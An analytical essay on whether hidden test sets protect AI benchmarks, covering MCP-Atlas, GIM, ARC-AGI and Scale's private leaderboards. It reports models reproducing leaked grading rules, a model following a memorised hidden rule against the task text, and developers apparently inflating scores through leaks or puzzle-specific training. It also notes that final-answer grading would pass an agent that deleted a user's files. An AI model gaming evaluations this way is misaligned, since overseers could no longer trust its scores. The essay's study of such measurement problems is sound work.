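Bandi and colleagues randomly split the 1,000 tasks in MCP-Atlas into two halves. They published one half, along with the facts that a correct answer must contain and a worked sequence of steps for each task, and kept the other half private. They ran 20 models on both halves, and 19 scored higher on the public one. The gap (public score minus private score) ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points across the 20 models, and models from the same developer tended to have similar gaps.

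| Developer | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | +8.4 |
| Google | +5.2 |
| Anthropic | +4.8 |
| Open-weight models | +3.8 |

Only Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China, did better on the private half. The gaps did not follow overall ability, so the strongest models were not the most affected.

Bandi and colleagues treat a gap as a reason to look more closely, and don't call this one contamination. They list as possible causes exposure to the tasks, chance in how the tasks were split between the published and hidden sets, and differences in how the test runs on each developer's system. This caution seems right, though we can conclude a little more from the numbers.

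Some of the gap between the public and private halves could be due to chance in how the tasks were split. For a model that passes about two-thirds of the tasks, the difference between two random halves of 500 tasks each has a standard error of about 3 points, so a single gap of 5 points is unremarkable. The models' gaps are not independent, because every model faces the same split. If the private half happens to contain harder tasks, nearly all of the models will do worse on it. The developers' figures imply an average gap of about 6 points. Even if every model failed exactly the same tasks, which would give chance its largest effect, a random split would produce a shared gap that large only about one time in twenty, so chance could explain most of the average gap, but not easily.

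The clustering by developer is less suspicious than it looks, because successive models from one company share training data and methods and so tend to fail the same tasks. If the private half contains a few more tasks of a kind that OpenAI's models handle badly, all six will show a larger gap. Their results are therefore closer to one or two independent observations than to six.

OpenAI released o3 Pro, one of the six models, in June 2025, and probably trained it before the public tasks appeared. If so, a leak into training data cannot explain its gap, which must be at least 7.0 points, the smallest gap among OpenAI's models. Whatever does explain it may also account for much of the gap in the newer models. An agent could still have found the published tasks during the test, since several of the tools are search engines, but this is unlikely for o3 Pro, which used no tools in 40% of the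 tasks it failed.

A tester could distinguish between these explanations by comparing models from before and after the tasks were published. If the gap is the same in both groups, the split caused it, but if the gap appears only in the later models, exposure is the better explanation.

### GIM and the value of a baseline

GIM has 615 public problems and 205 private ones. It places models on a common scale using item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions. Scores are measured in logits, and the whole leaderboard spans roughly 3 logits. Public and private results have a correlation of about 0.97, which might suggest that publishing questions does little harm.

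The researchers tested every model before they published any of the 820 problems, and they used only services whose operators had agreed not to train on the data. If the operators kept to that, no model had seen either the public part or the hidden part. The result therefore shows that the two parts are well matched. Only tests of later models can show what happens once thousands of people can download the public part.

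The measurement is still a useful baseline because it shows how large the gaps are when exposure is close to impossible. The typical absolute difference between a model's public and private results was 0.13 logits, and one configuration in twenty differed by more than about 0.45. *GIM* warns against ranking models that are within about 0.1 logits of each other. So even without cheating, switching question sets can shift a model by more than the distance to its neighbours on the leaderboard.

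Meta's researchers plan to review any model whose public and private results differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference. Most models' scores on the full test have a 95% interval of about ±0.05 logits. If the questions in both parts are equally informative, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, which puts the threshold for review at about 0.12. But the typical gap among models that had never seen the problems was 0.13, so by this rough calculation the rule would flag about half of them. This is probably because the standard error leaves out some real variation, such as a model being unusually good at a few of the problems in one part.

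It is better to compare a model's public advantage with the advantages measured before the questions were published. If no more than one configuration in twenty had an advantage above 0.45 logits before publication, and a later version of a model shows an advantage of 0.6, exposure is a serious possibility. The gaps in MCP-Atlas are harder to interpret, mainly because it reports no pre-publication figures.

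### Changed tasks and recalled grading rules

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, reaches a gloomier conclusion about leaks, using methods that do not need a hidden set. It first repeats a study by Lo and Lo (2026), who created a benchmark called MaxxBench by altering 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. Lo and Lo changed each task's requirements or starting code, then updated the solutions and grading tests to match. A typical change requires file names to be in lower case.

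| Tasks solved | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Changed version | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop (points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

A model that understood the original task should cope with lower-case file names, so the drops suggest that both models rely partly on familiarity. The drops do not show how much, because an unusual requirement adds another way to fail, and a model that had never seen DeepSWE might also do worse on the changed tasks. Measuring that effect would require testing such a model, the same problem that ImageNet's replicators faced. The comparison is also fairly small, with four attempts at each original task and two at each changed one.

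In a report for R40 Research, Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden grading tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted such a rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

The replication tested models on version 4.0 of the benchmark in two ways. In the first, each model worked normally, and an automatic judge searched its reasoning for rules that appeared neither in the task nor in anything the model had read while working. In the second, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning, so that the model went on to list the instructions it had supposedly received.

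| Method | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

Some of these matches could be good guesses. In the Bach chorale task described earlier, for example, a model might produce similar vocal ranges because harmony textbooks give ranges for each voice. The older model provides a rough control, because it was presumably trained on the same textbooks and matched far fewer rules. Another case is harder to explain by general knowledge. In a task about radioactivity in food, Kimi K3.1 Pro considered a correction that made physical sense but rejected it as forbidden by the instructions, although the task contained no such prohibition. It then submitted a figure that the grader accepted.

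The rules came from tests that are "hidden" only from the agent at work. Terminal-Bench develops its tasks in the open and distributes the benchmark, along with the software for running it, through an online hub. Anyone who collected that material, on purpose or by accident, could have trained on the grading rules, though *Benchleaking* does not trace how the rules reached the model. The finding is therefore good evidence that a published benchmark leaks, including its grader, but it does not show whether secrecy works for questions that never leave the tester's control.

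### What a leaked question is worth

The last part of *Benchleaking* concerns base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and a question from each of 20 published benchmarks, then let them keep writing after they answered. They counted another question from the same test as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its options and the reference answer.

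ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited 96.3% of HumanEval (a test of short programs), 85.4% of OpenBookQA (a science quiz) and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek's model recited 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

The method produces false alarms. All four models seemed to recite between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including the two that recited almost nothing else. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that has just read one can often write the other. The researchers noticed the problem because the figure was similar for every model, and they excluded the WinoGrande result as evidence.

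To estimate what the leaks were worth, they recalculated each score with every recited question marked wrong, and called the result the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but this result depends on the harsh assumption that a model could not have solved any of the questions it recited. ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91% to 17%, and few people would believe that a current model can solve only 17% of these school problems unaided.

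The published figures allow a comparison between the questions ERNIE recited and those it did not.

| Benchmark | Score on recited questions | Score on the others |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 100% (6 questions) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| GSM8K | 92.4% | about 86.5% |

The differences are small, but ERNIE may well have trained on the whole of each test and recited only part of it, which would inflate both columns. It would therefore be just as hasty to conclude that the leaks hardly mattered. A comparison within the test may remove too little, while the Anti-Hack score removes too much.

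The ranking depends on where the truth lies between them. If each of the four models could have earned the same share of its lost points without having seen the test, ERNIE would return to first place once that share passed about 65%. A matched hidden set would measure the share directly. Reciting a test proves that a model has seen it, which a score gap alone can't do. A hidden set shows how many points the model gained from having seen it. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a full diagnosis because they had both kinds of evidence.

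This also explains why the 2026 results seem to disagree. GIM compared two unseen sets and found them equal. MCP-Atlas compared a published set with an unpublished one but has no measurement from before publication. *Benchleaking* looked mainly at tests that had been on the web for years, but also at a newer one whose graders were in circulation. A benchmark could pass through all of these conditions over time, starting like GIM and ending like HumanEval.

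### Sixty benchmarks and the question of saturation

Each comparison so far has concerned a single test. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and concluded that private test sets give no measurable protection against saturation. If the same were true of leaks and tuning, there would be little reason to pay for hidden questions.

Their measure of saturation uses the five best scores on a benchmark. Let s₁ be the highest score, s₅ the fifth highest and n the number of questions. The calculation has three steps:

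1. Estimate the random error in the difference between the two scores: E = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n ).
2. Divide the difference by that error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / E.
3. Convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1: index = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means that the top five models are too close to separate. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The error is 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which counts as very high.

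The error calculation is unusual in dividing by √n, where standard statistics would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated just because of their size. With n in place of √n, the error for MATH-500 shrinks to 0.7 points and its index falls to 0.14, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this change on all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the finding that 29 of the 60 are highly saturated, which depends heavily on the use of √n.

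Their comparison of public and private benchmarks has a more basic weakness, which is that it includes 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones. Of these 60 benchmarks, 29 are saturated. Four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated 6.5% of the time. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, which is the best possible outcome for secrecy, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

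Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values, which contain more information than a count, but four cases are still very few. With groups this size, a comparison of averages has the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations. That is a huge effect, and a hidden set could be well worth using even if its effect were much smaller. The statistical model they fitted to all the factors together relies on the same four cases. With so few cases, failing to find a difference is almost no evidence that there is none.

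The labels "public" and "private" are also crude, and two of the tests on their list don't fit neatly under either. GLUE, a language test, publishes its test questions but withholds the answers. ARC-AGI has both published and hidden sets.

A larger sample would not solve the deeper problem that a test can saturate without any leaks. Akhtar and colleagues say that when all the best models do well on a valid test, they may simply have mastered the task. Hiding the questions is meant to stop leaks from inflating scores, but it can't keep the task difficult as models improve.

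Contamination can make a benchmark look less saturated. ERNIE's base model recited 34.6% of GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while the models from DeepSeek and Tencent recited none. If one developer's model has memorised a third of a test and its rivals' have not, their scores will probably move apart. The saturation index would then fall, even though the benchmark had not become better at telling models apart.

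A high index also does not mean that the best models are near full marks. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as requiring scores near full marks, and call a tie at a lower level stagnation, but their formula has no term for how close scores are to full marks. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to avoid contamination, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. The new questions may have prevented contamination, but the top models' scores are still close together.

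Some of the study's positive findings also call for caution. Larger tests have lower indices partly because the formula gives them a smaller error and a larger R. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% are saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but this difference is not statistically significant on its own. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated tuning to a fixed test narrows the differences between models, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. Models have also improved a great deal in five years, so an old test would become saturated even if nobody had tuned to it.

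A convincing study of whether hiding questions helps would track benchmarks that have both published and hidden questions, starting at release, and check whether the published questions stop distinguishing between models sooner than the hidden ones do. GIM and MCP-Atlas could both provide the data within a few years.

### Failures that both sets omit

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives three conditions that a passing score must meet before it supports a claim about a coding agent's ability. The test must resemble the work the agent will do, the agent must not have seen the solution, and the grader must reject wrong answers. The gap between public and private scores addresses only the second condition. Problems with the first or third normally affect both sets alike, so they cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

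Careful matching causes this. A tester who splits a pool at random, or follows the original procedure to write new questions, gives the hidden set the same coverage as the published one. All 1,000 MCP-Atlas tasks are in English, and each is a single request, so the agent can't ask what the user meant. An agent that fails in Turkish, or guesses when it should ask, will do equally well on the published and hidden halves. GIM is also in English and uses single requests, and it contains no audio or video.

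Language models judge the answers in both benchmarks, so a writing style that gets undeserved credit on published questions will get it on hidden ones too. GIM reduces this risk by using five judges and correcting for how lenient each one is. This works if one judge is too generous overall, but not if all five overrate answers written in the same confident tone.

For safety, the most serious omissions concern behaviour that the score does not measure. MCP-Atlas passes or fails an agent on its final answer alone. This is sensible for measuring skill, since there may be several good ways to reach an answer, and Bandi and colleagues say that the benchmark does not certify an agent as safe. But some of the tools can change files and run commands, so an agent that deleted a user's files on the way to a correct answer would pass, whether the task was public or private. If every developer's agent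 tended to do this, all of them could still score well on both the public and private tasks, with no gap between the two scores.

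## The record of ARC-AGI's hidden questions

The MCP-Atlas comparison covers a single point in time. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has a longer record because its makers have kept part of it hidden since 2019 and have replaced the whole test twice. The AI researcher François Chollet created the first version. In April 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the benchmark.

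### The puzzles and who sees them

A task in the first two versions consists of small coloured grids. The solver studies a few worked examples, infers the rule behind them and applies it to a new grid. In this made-up task, the numbers stand for colours:

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
3 0 0     3 0 0       0 0 0     0 6 0       0 0 0
0 0 0  →  3 0 0       0 6 0  →  0 6 0       0 0 0  →  ?
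0 0 0     3 0 0       0 0 0     0 6 0       0 0 3
```

The rule here is that a coloured square fills its column, so the answer has 3s down the right-hand side. Every cell must be correct, and the solver gets two attempts. Real tasks use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and each task follows its own rule. People see the grids as coloured squares, while a language model usually receives them as numbers.

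Version 3 replaced the puzzles with simple games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on them, explains that players get no instructions and must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. The score for each level is the ratio of a typical person's number of actions to the player's, squared. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%.

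| Version | Launched | Public | Semi-private | Fully private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 400 training, 400 evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | March 2025 | 1,000 training, 120 evaluation | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | March 2026 | 25 | 55 | 55 |

Version 1 originally had a single hidden set of 200 tasks. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper about a program for solving ARC puzzles, reports that the organisers split the set in half in 2024 so that they could test models that need an outside connection. This exposed one half to developers' servers and kept the other half safe.

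The foundation uses the fully private tasks to score its annual competition on Kaggle. Competitors submit a program that runs without internet access for up to 12 hours on four modest graphics processors. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, can generate about 62,000 tokens (word fragments) per test grid within those limits. A frontier model would not fit within them, so the strongest models are never tested on the best-protected questions.

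### The testing policy

The semi-private questions leave ARC Prize's control at every test, so the foundation's *Official Testing Policy* tries to limit who receives them and what happens to them. Developers must sign zero-data-retention agreements, promising not to store the questions. The foundation also keeps web search switched off, because a model's search queries could reveal a task.

An outside tester can do little to check that a company has kept such a promise, and many companies have to keep it. ARC Prize's *Results* for 9 June to 20 November 2026 list 38 entries from 14 developers, all with scores on version 2. If each developer had a 2% chance of storing the questions by mistake, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 25%. ARC Prize accepts that some leakage is possible over time, which is one reason it plans a new version roughly every year.

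The foundation chooses which models to test. A commercial provider must have gross revenue of more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to build models that work generally. That pressure is probably weak here, because training a model on grid puzzles need not make it worse at anything customers pay for.

Developers may not use the tests to improve a model step by step, and the foundation reports one unaveraged run per configuration. These limits keep the feedback far below what the attacks described earlier require. OpenAI, for example, has five entries in the results for June to November. But single runs are noisy. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and 17.5% with a little reasoning in one series of runs. The difference could be a real quirk of the model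 or chance, and repeating each run would help to tell which.

The policy also caps each run at $10,000, but the foundation no longer keeps to that limit. Its 12 runs of Astra on the semi-private games each cost between $17,000 and $50,000 at retail prices, or about $359,000 in total. Cost also makes scores harder to compare over time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that when the foundation changed its instructions to models in June 2026, it decided against retesting six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. If the test had been public, someone else could have paid for the reruns.

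The remaining rules concern independence. The foundation relies on donations, some from AI companies, and names all its donors. It gives sponsors no access to hidden tasks and no say over testing or publication. Staff and board members with an interest in a company, such as shares or a pending job, must stay out of decisions about it. Three academics (Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra) review the policy and methods, but not individual results. These rules are sensible protections against favouritism, but none of them would detect a leak.

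### Scores on the three versions

Version 1 remained hard for AI systems for about five years. The winner of the first Kaggle competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the semi-private tasks in December 2024, at about $27 per task. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 could solve 92% at about $1 per task.

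Ten entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since scored exactly 98.5% on version 1. (A task can contain more than one test grid, so half marks are possible.) The repeated score suggests that the models are failing the same one or two tasks. Those tasks may be unusually hard, or their answers may be ambiguous. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people solved all of version 1's private tasks between them, which makes a wrong answer key less likely. If the test were public, anyone could inspect the tasks to find out why the models fail them.

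Scores rose faster on version 2. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and the best entry solved 24% of the fully private tasks at $0.20 each. In December 2025 the leading commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% of the semi-private tasks at $2.20 each, according to ARC Prize. A program by the startup Poetiq had Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers, which raised its score from 31% at $0.81 a task to 54% at $31. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 reached 72% at $2.74 a task.

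| Date (2026) | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 72.1% | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

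The scores in the table come from semi-private sets, so a leak could have raised them. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that four teams in the version 2 competition had passed 85% on the fully private tasks, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A leak is very unlikely to explain these results, because the programs ran offline on questions that had never been sent to a developer. The results do not prove that leaks didn't raise the commercial scores, but they show that a system can exceed 90% without having seen the questions.

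The jump on version 3 from 7.8% to nearly 100% in two months partly reflects a change in how the foundation ran the test. A model plays each game through a harness, software that passes it the screen and manages its memory. The foundation's standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. A second harness, the provider adapter, uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long histories. On the same 55 hidden games, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%.

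Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, says developers may use general settings available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark. This rule is reasonable, but it means a score on hidden questions also depends on test conditions, which here made a difference of 37 points.

The squared scoring also makes progress look more sudden. A model that completes a level slowly earns almost nothing, and its score rises sharply once it plays about as efficiently as a person. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

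### What the public–private gap can show

The foundation uses the gap between public and semi-private scores to check systems submitted by outside developers. It accepts a new score only if the two are in "good agreement", which it defines differently for each version:

| Version | Set on which it expects higher scores | Largest accepted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public | 10 points |
| 2 | Neither | 3 points |
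| 3 | Semi-private | 15 points |

The band for version 2 is narrow because the foundation tried to make the sets equally hard by testing tasks on more than 400 people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* puts the expected difference between the sets at less than one percentage point for a system that has not overfitted, but that can hold only on average. If the tasks were divided at random, such a system that solves 75% of them would fall outside the 3-point band more than half the time, by chance alone on 120 questions. Matching the sets by how hard people find them should help, but probably not enough, since a model may struggle with tasks that people find easy.

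The published gaps are all small, and all of them favour the public set:

| System | Version | Public | Semi-private | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality-driven search | 2 | 76.1% | 72.9% | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 95.0% | 90.4% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 98.8% | 97.5% | +1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 4.9% | 1.4% | +3.5 |

The first row comes from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes a system that generates many candidate answers and has a model judge them. Its developer tuned it on the public evaluation tasks and interprets the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. That is plausible, though chance alone could hide or create a gap of several points. The public figures for Opus 5, 114 of 120 and 395 of 400, count the tasks marked as passed in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The 4.6-point gap for Opus 5 could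 also be due to chance.

A larger drop would still need careful interpretation. In 2025 Poetiq reported that many language models did much worse on version 1's semi-private tasks than on its public ones. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) attributed this to likely contamination. But the foundation says version 1's public tasks are easier, so even a model that had seen none of them should do better on the public set.

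The foundation also watches how the gap changes, and states in its policy that a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private set has been exposed. The reasoning is that public scores are already inflated because the public questions have leaked, so if the semi-private questions leak too, scores on them will rise toward the public scores.

A gap can also narrow because models improve. Suppose one model fails 10% of the public tasks and 20% of the hidden ones, a gap of 10 points. If its successor fails half as many of each, the gap shrinks to 5 points without any leak. As both scores approach 100%, the gap has to disappear. Practice on similar puzzles has the same effect, because it helps with both sets. Since the best models now score near the maximum on versions 1 and 2, a narrow gap there is almost no evidence that the hidden tasks were exposed.

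For version 3, the rule may even have the effect backwards. If the hidden games are easier, as the policy states, scores on them are already higher, so a leak of those games would widen the gap, while a leak of the public games would narrow it.

Comparing scores on the semi-private and fully private sets would be more informative. The two are supposed to be equally hard, but only the semi-private set has been sent to developers' servers. The competition already runs each program on both. If an open model had learned leaked semi-private tasks, programs built on it would tend to do better on those than on the private ones. This check can't cover closed commercial models, which are never run on the private set. For them, the foundation could hold back some semi-private tasks for a year, then compare scores on those with scores on the tasks already in use.

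### Are version 3's public games easier or harder?

The foundation has given opposite answers on whether the public games are easier than the hidden ones. Its launch paper describes the public games as deliberately easier for both people and AI. In June 2026 the foundation gave that as the reason Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the hidden ones. The current policy, written after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, describes the public games as harder.

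Both statements could be right for the models of their time. In June the best models completed little beyond the opening levels, and clearer public games would have helped them most. The 3.5-point difference was small, less than a model would gain by fully solving one of the 25 games. A strong model loses points mainly on the hardest games, and the public set has some very hard ones. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only 2 of 14 people solved one public game and 2 of 12 another. Failing one game completely lowers a model's score by 4 points on the public set but by less than 2 on the hidden set.

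This explanation is a guess, because the policy gives no figures for its claim. The foundation released detailed human results only for the public games, which people solved in 145 of 342 attempts. The same figure for the hidden games would show which set is harder for people. For now, the safest conclusion is that the designers meant the public games to be easier, that they were easier for at least one early model, and that the foundation now expects the reverse. If a model's strength affects which set it finds harder, the gap on version 3 is very weak evidence about leaks.

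### Overfitting to a known type of question

Chollet and his colleagues believe that models have overfit to the hidden questions without seeing them, a problem they call knowledge overfitting. If the public and hidden tasks are similar enough, a model trained on a huge number of puzzles of that type will do well on both.

The launch paper for version 3 describes how a developer could do this:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
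2. Have it solve them, and use a program to check the answers.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat, for millions of puzzles if necessary.

If a developer trains a model on enough invented puzzles, most hidden tasks will resemble something in the training data. Secrecy doesn't prevent this because it protects the test's content but not its design, and the developer needs to know only the type of question, which the public tasks show. Like practice with a test's format, this training raises both public and hidden scores, so comparing them won't detect it.

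The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but in its reasoning it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

That conclusion seems right, but it is narrower than the theory it supports. The public tasks and many papers about them are online, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web pages without training on invented puzzles. The remark shows that the model recognised the type of test, but not how much this helped. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect or tell whether developers caused it deliberately.

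The competition gives a rough idea of how much preparing for one type of puzzle can raise scores. Competitors can prepare for ARC puzzles, and NVIDIA's winning team in 2025 relied heavily on invented ones. Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on the competition's hardware, scored 42.4% on version 2's semi-private set when the foundation tested it as a general model. Chen's specialised system, running on similarly limited hardware, scored 91.25% on the fully private set. Better search methods and perhaps a better base model also contributed to the 49-point difference, so preparation may account for only part of it. Still, the result shows that a system built for one type of puzzle can score highly without seeing the hidden questions.

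This kind of preparation isn't always a fault. A model that has practised on a million grid puzzles is better at grid puzzles, and its score on new ones is accurate. The score misleads only when people treat it as a measure of something broader, such as how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar skills, which is what ARC is meant to measure.

As one defence, version 3 has only 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, whereas version 2 has 1,120 public tasks and 240 hidden ones. The designers also gave the hidden games different mechanics, so that training on copies of the public games would help less. The foundation leaves scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying recorded human moves.

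Early tests showed why hidden games were necessary. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0% on a different game. A harness built around known games can thus help greatly on some new games and not at all on others. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) later reported near-perfect results on the 25 public games, but could not rule out that the models had seen them in training.

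It is harder to stop a developer from training on thousands of invented games. The foundation says it will focus on models without special preparation for ARC, but it cannot inspect their training data. Some of the progress on version 3 may therefore come from practice with similar games, and some from general improvements in how agents remember and plan. The scores alone cannot separate the two, but the large effect of the provider adapter, which uses general features, supports the second explanation.

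### Replacing the benchmark every year

ARC Prize launched version 2 on 24 March 2025 and version 3 on 25 March 2026, according to its *Blog*. Version 3 separates models that score about the same on the older versions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on version 1. They score 83.9% and 81.7% on version 2, and 72.4% and 2.6% on version 3. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap on version 3, but probably not most of it.

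Changing the type of test also exposed a weakness that models from four developers shared and that the older versions had missed. When version 3 launched, the best models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on games that members of the public could solve. More hidden grid puzzles would not have revealed this, because those puzzles never require a player to explore or to work out the goal. The harness results suggest that the weakness lay partly in how the models kept track of long games, not only in their reasoning.

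GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the new version in September 2026, just over five months after the launch. Building the test had taken longer. The foundation held a preview competition with six games in July 2025, eight months before the launch, and its staff tested 414 candidate games on people to choose the final 135. With a yearly schedule, the foundation therefore spent the second half of the cycle without a test that could separate the very best models. In September it was still exploring what the next test should measure, and the candidates included open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

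The foundation has replaced its test twice but remains the evaluator, designing each version around tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Version 3's games also have fixed rules and definite goals, as the foundation acknowledges, so none of the three versions would detect a failure that appears only in open-ended work.

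## Private leaderboards run by companies

ARC Prize relies on donations, but Scale AI sells training data to AI developers. It also runs some of the best-known private leaderboards, which rank some of its own customers. These leaderboards help show what secret questions can protect against when the tester is a business.

### How the SEAL leaderboards work

Scale set up its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) in November 2023 and opened the leaderboards six months later. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) explains that experts in each subject write the questions from scratch. Scale uses interviews and sample tasks with known solutions to vet the people who judge the answers. It pays for everything, publishes the scores and a description of its methods, and keeps the questions private. The first boards covered coding, instruction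 following, mathematics (using GSM1k, the school problems described earlier) and Spanish.

Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so Scale has to send the questions there, which makes these sets semi-private. Its main safeguard is to admit a model to a board only the first time any model from its developer receives the questions. If a company's June model takes the test, its September model normally can't appear until Scale has written new questions. Scale allows exceptions for major launches when it thinks the risk is low, and has promised to show those models in grey with a warning.

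This rule would be stronger than anything ARC Prize does if Scale followed it strictly. A developer could not tune a later model to the scores or gain anything by logging the questions. But Scale would have to replace its questions about as fast as developers release models. At launch, it said it aimed to refresh the boards several times a year, but Truong and colleagues describe the updates as irregular.

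Scale seems to apply the rule loosely. Scale Labs, the research group that took over SEAL's work in March 2026, still stated the rule in October. Yet one of Scale's private coding boards lists four Claude models, and Scale had already tested two of them before Anthropic released the others. Anthropic may have promised Scale not to store the questions, but that is a different and weaker protection.

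The collection has also become less secret. In 2024 Scale advertised private datasets that "can't be gamed", but Scale Labs now describes a mix of private and open datasets. In October 2026 its page listed 19 boards, none of them among the original four. The newer boards include MCP-Atlas, which is half public and half private.

*Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, discusses both Scale and Vals AI, another company with private leaderboards. Vals AI tests models on professional work such as law and finance. According to the article, both companies' hidden questions make the scores more reliable, but outsiders can see less of how the tests work.

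### SWE-bench Pro's three sets

Scale's coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, has one published set and two hidden ones. To make a task, Scale takes two successive versions of a real program, between which its programmers fixed a bug or added a feature. The agent receives the older version and a written description of the change. It passes if its code satisfies the tests for the new behaviour and doesn't break anything that worked before. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 of these tasks:

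| Set | Tasks | Source of the code | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 startups' private programs | Scores only |

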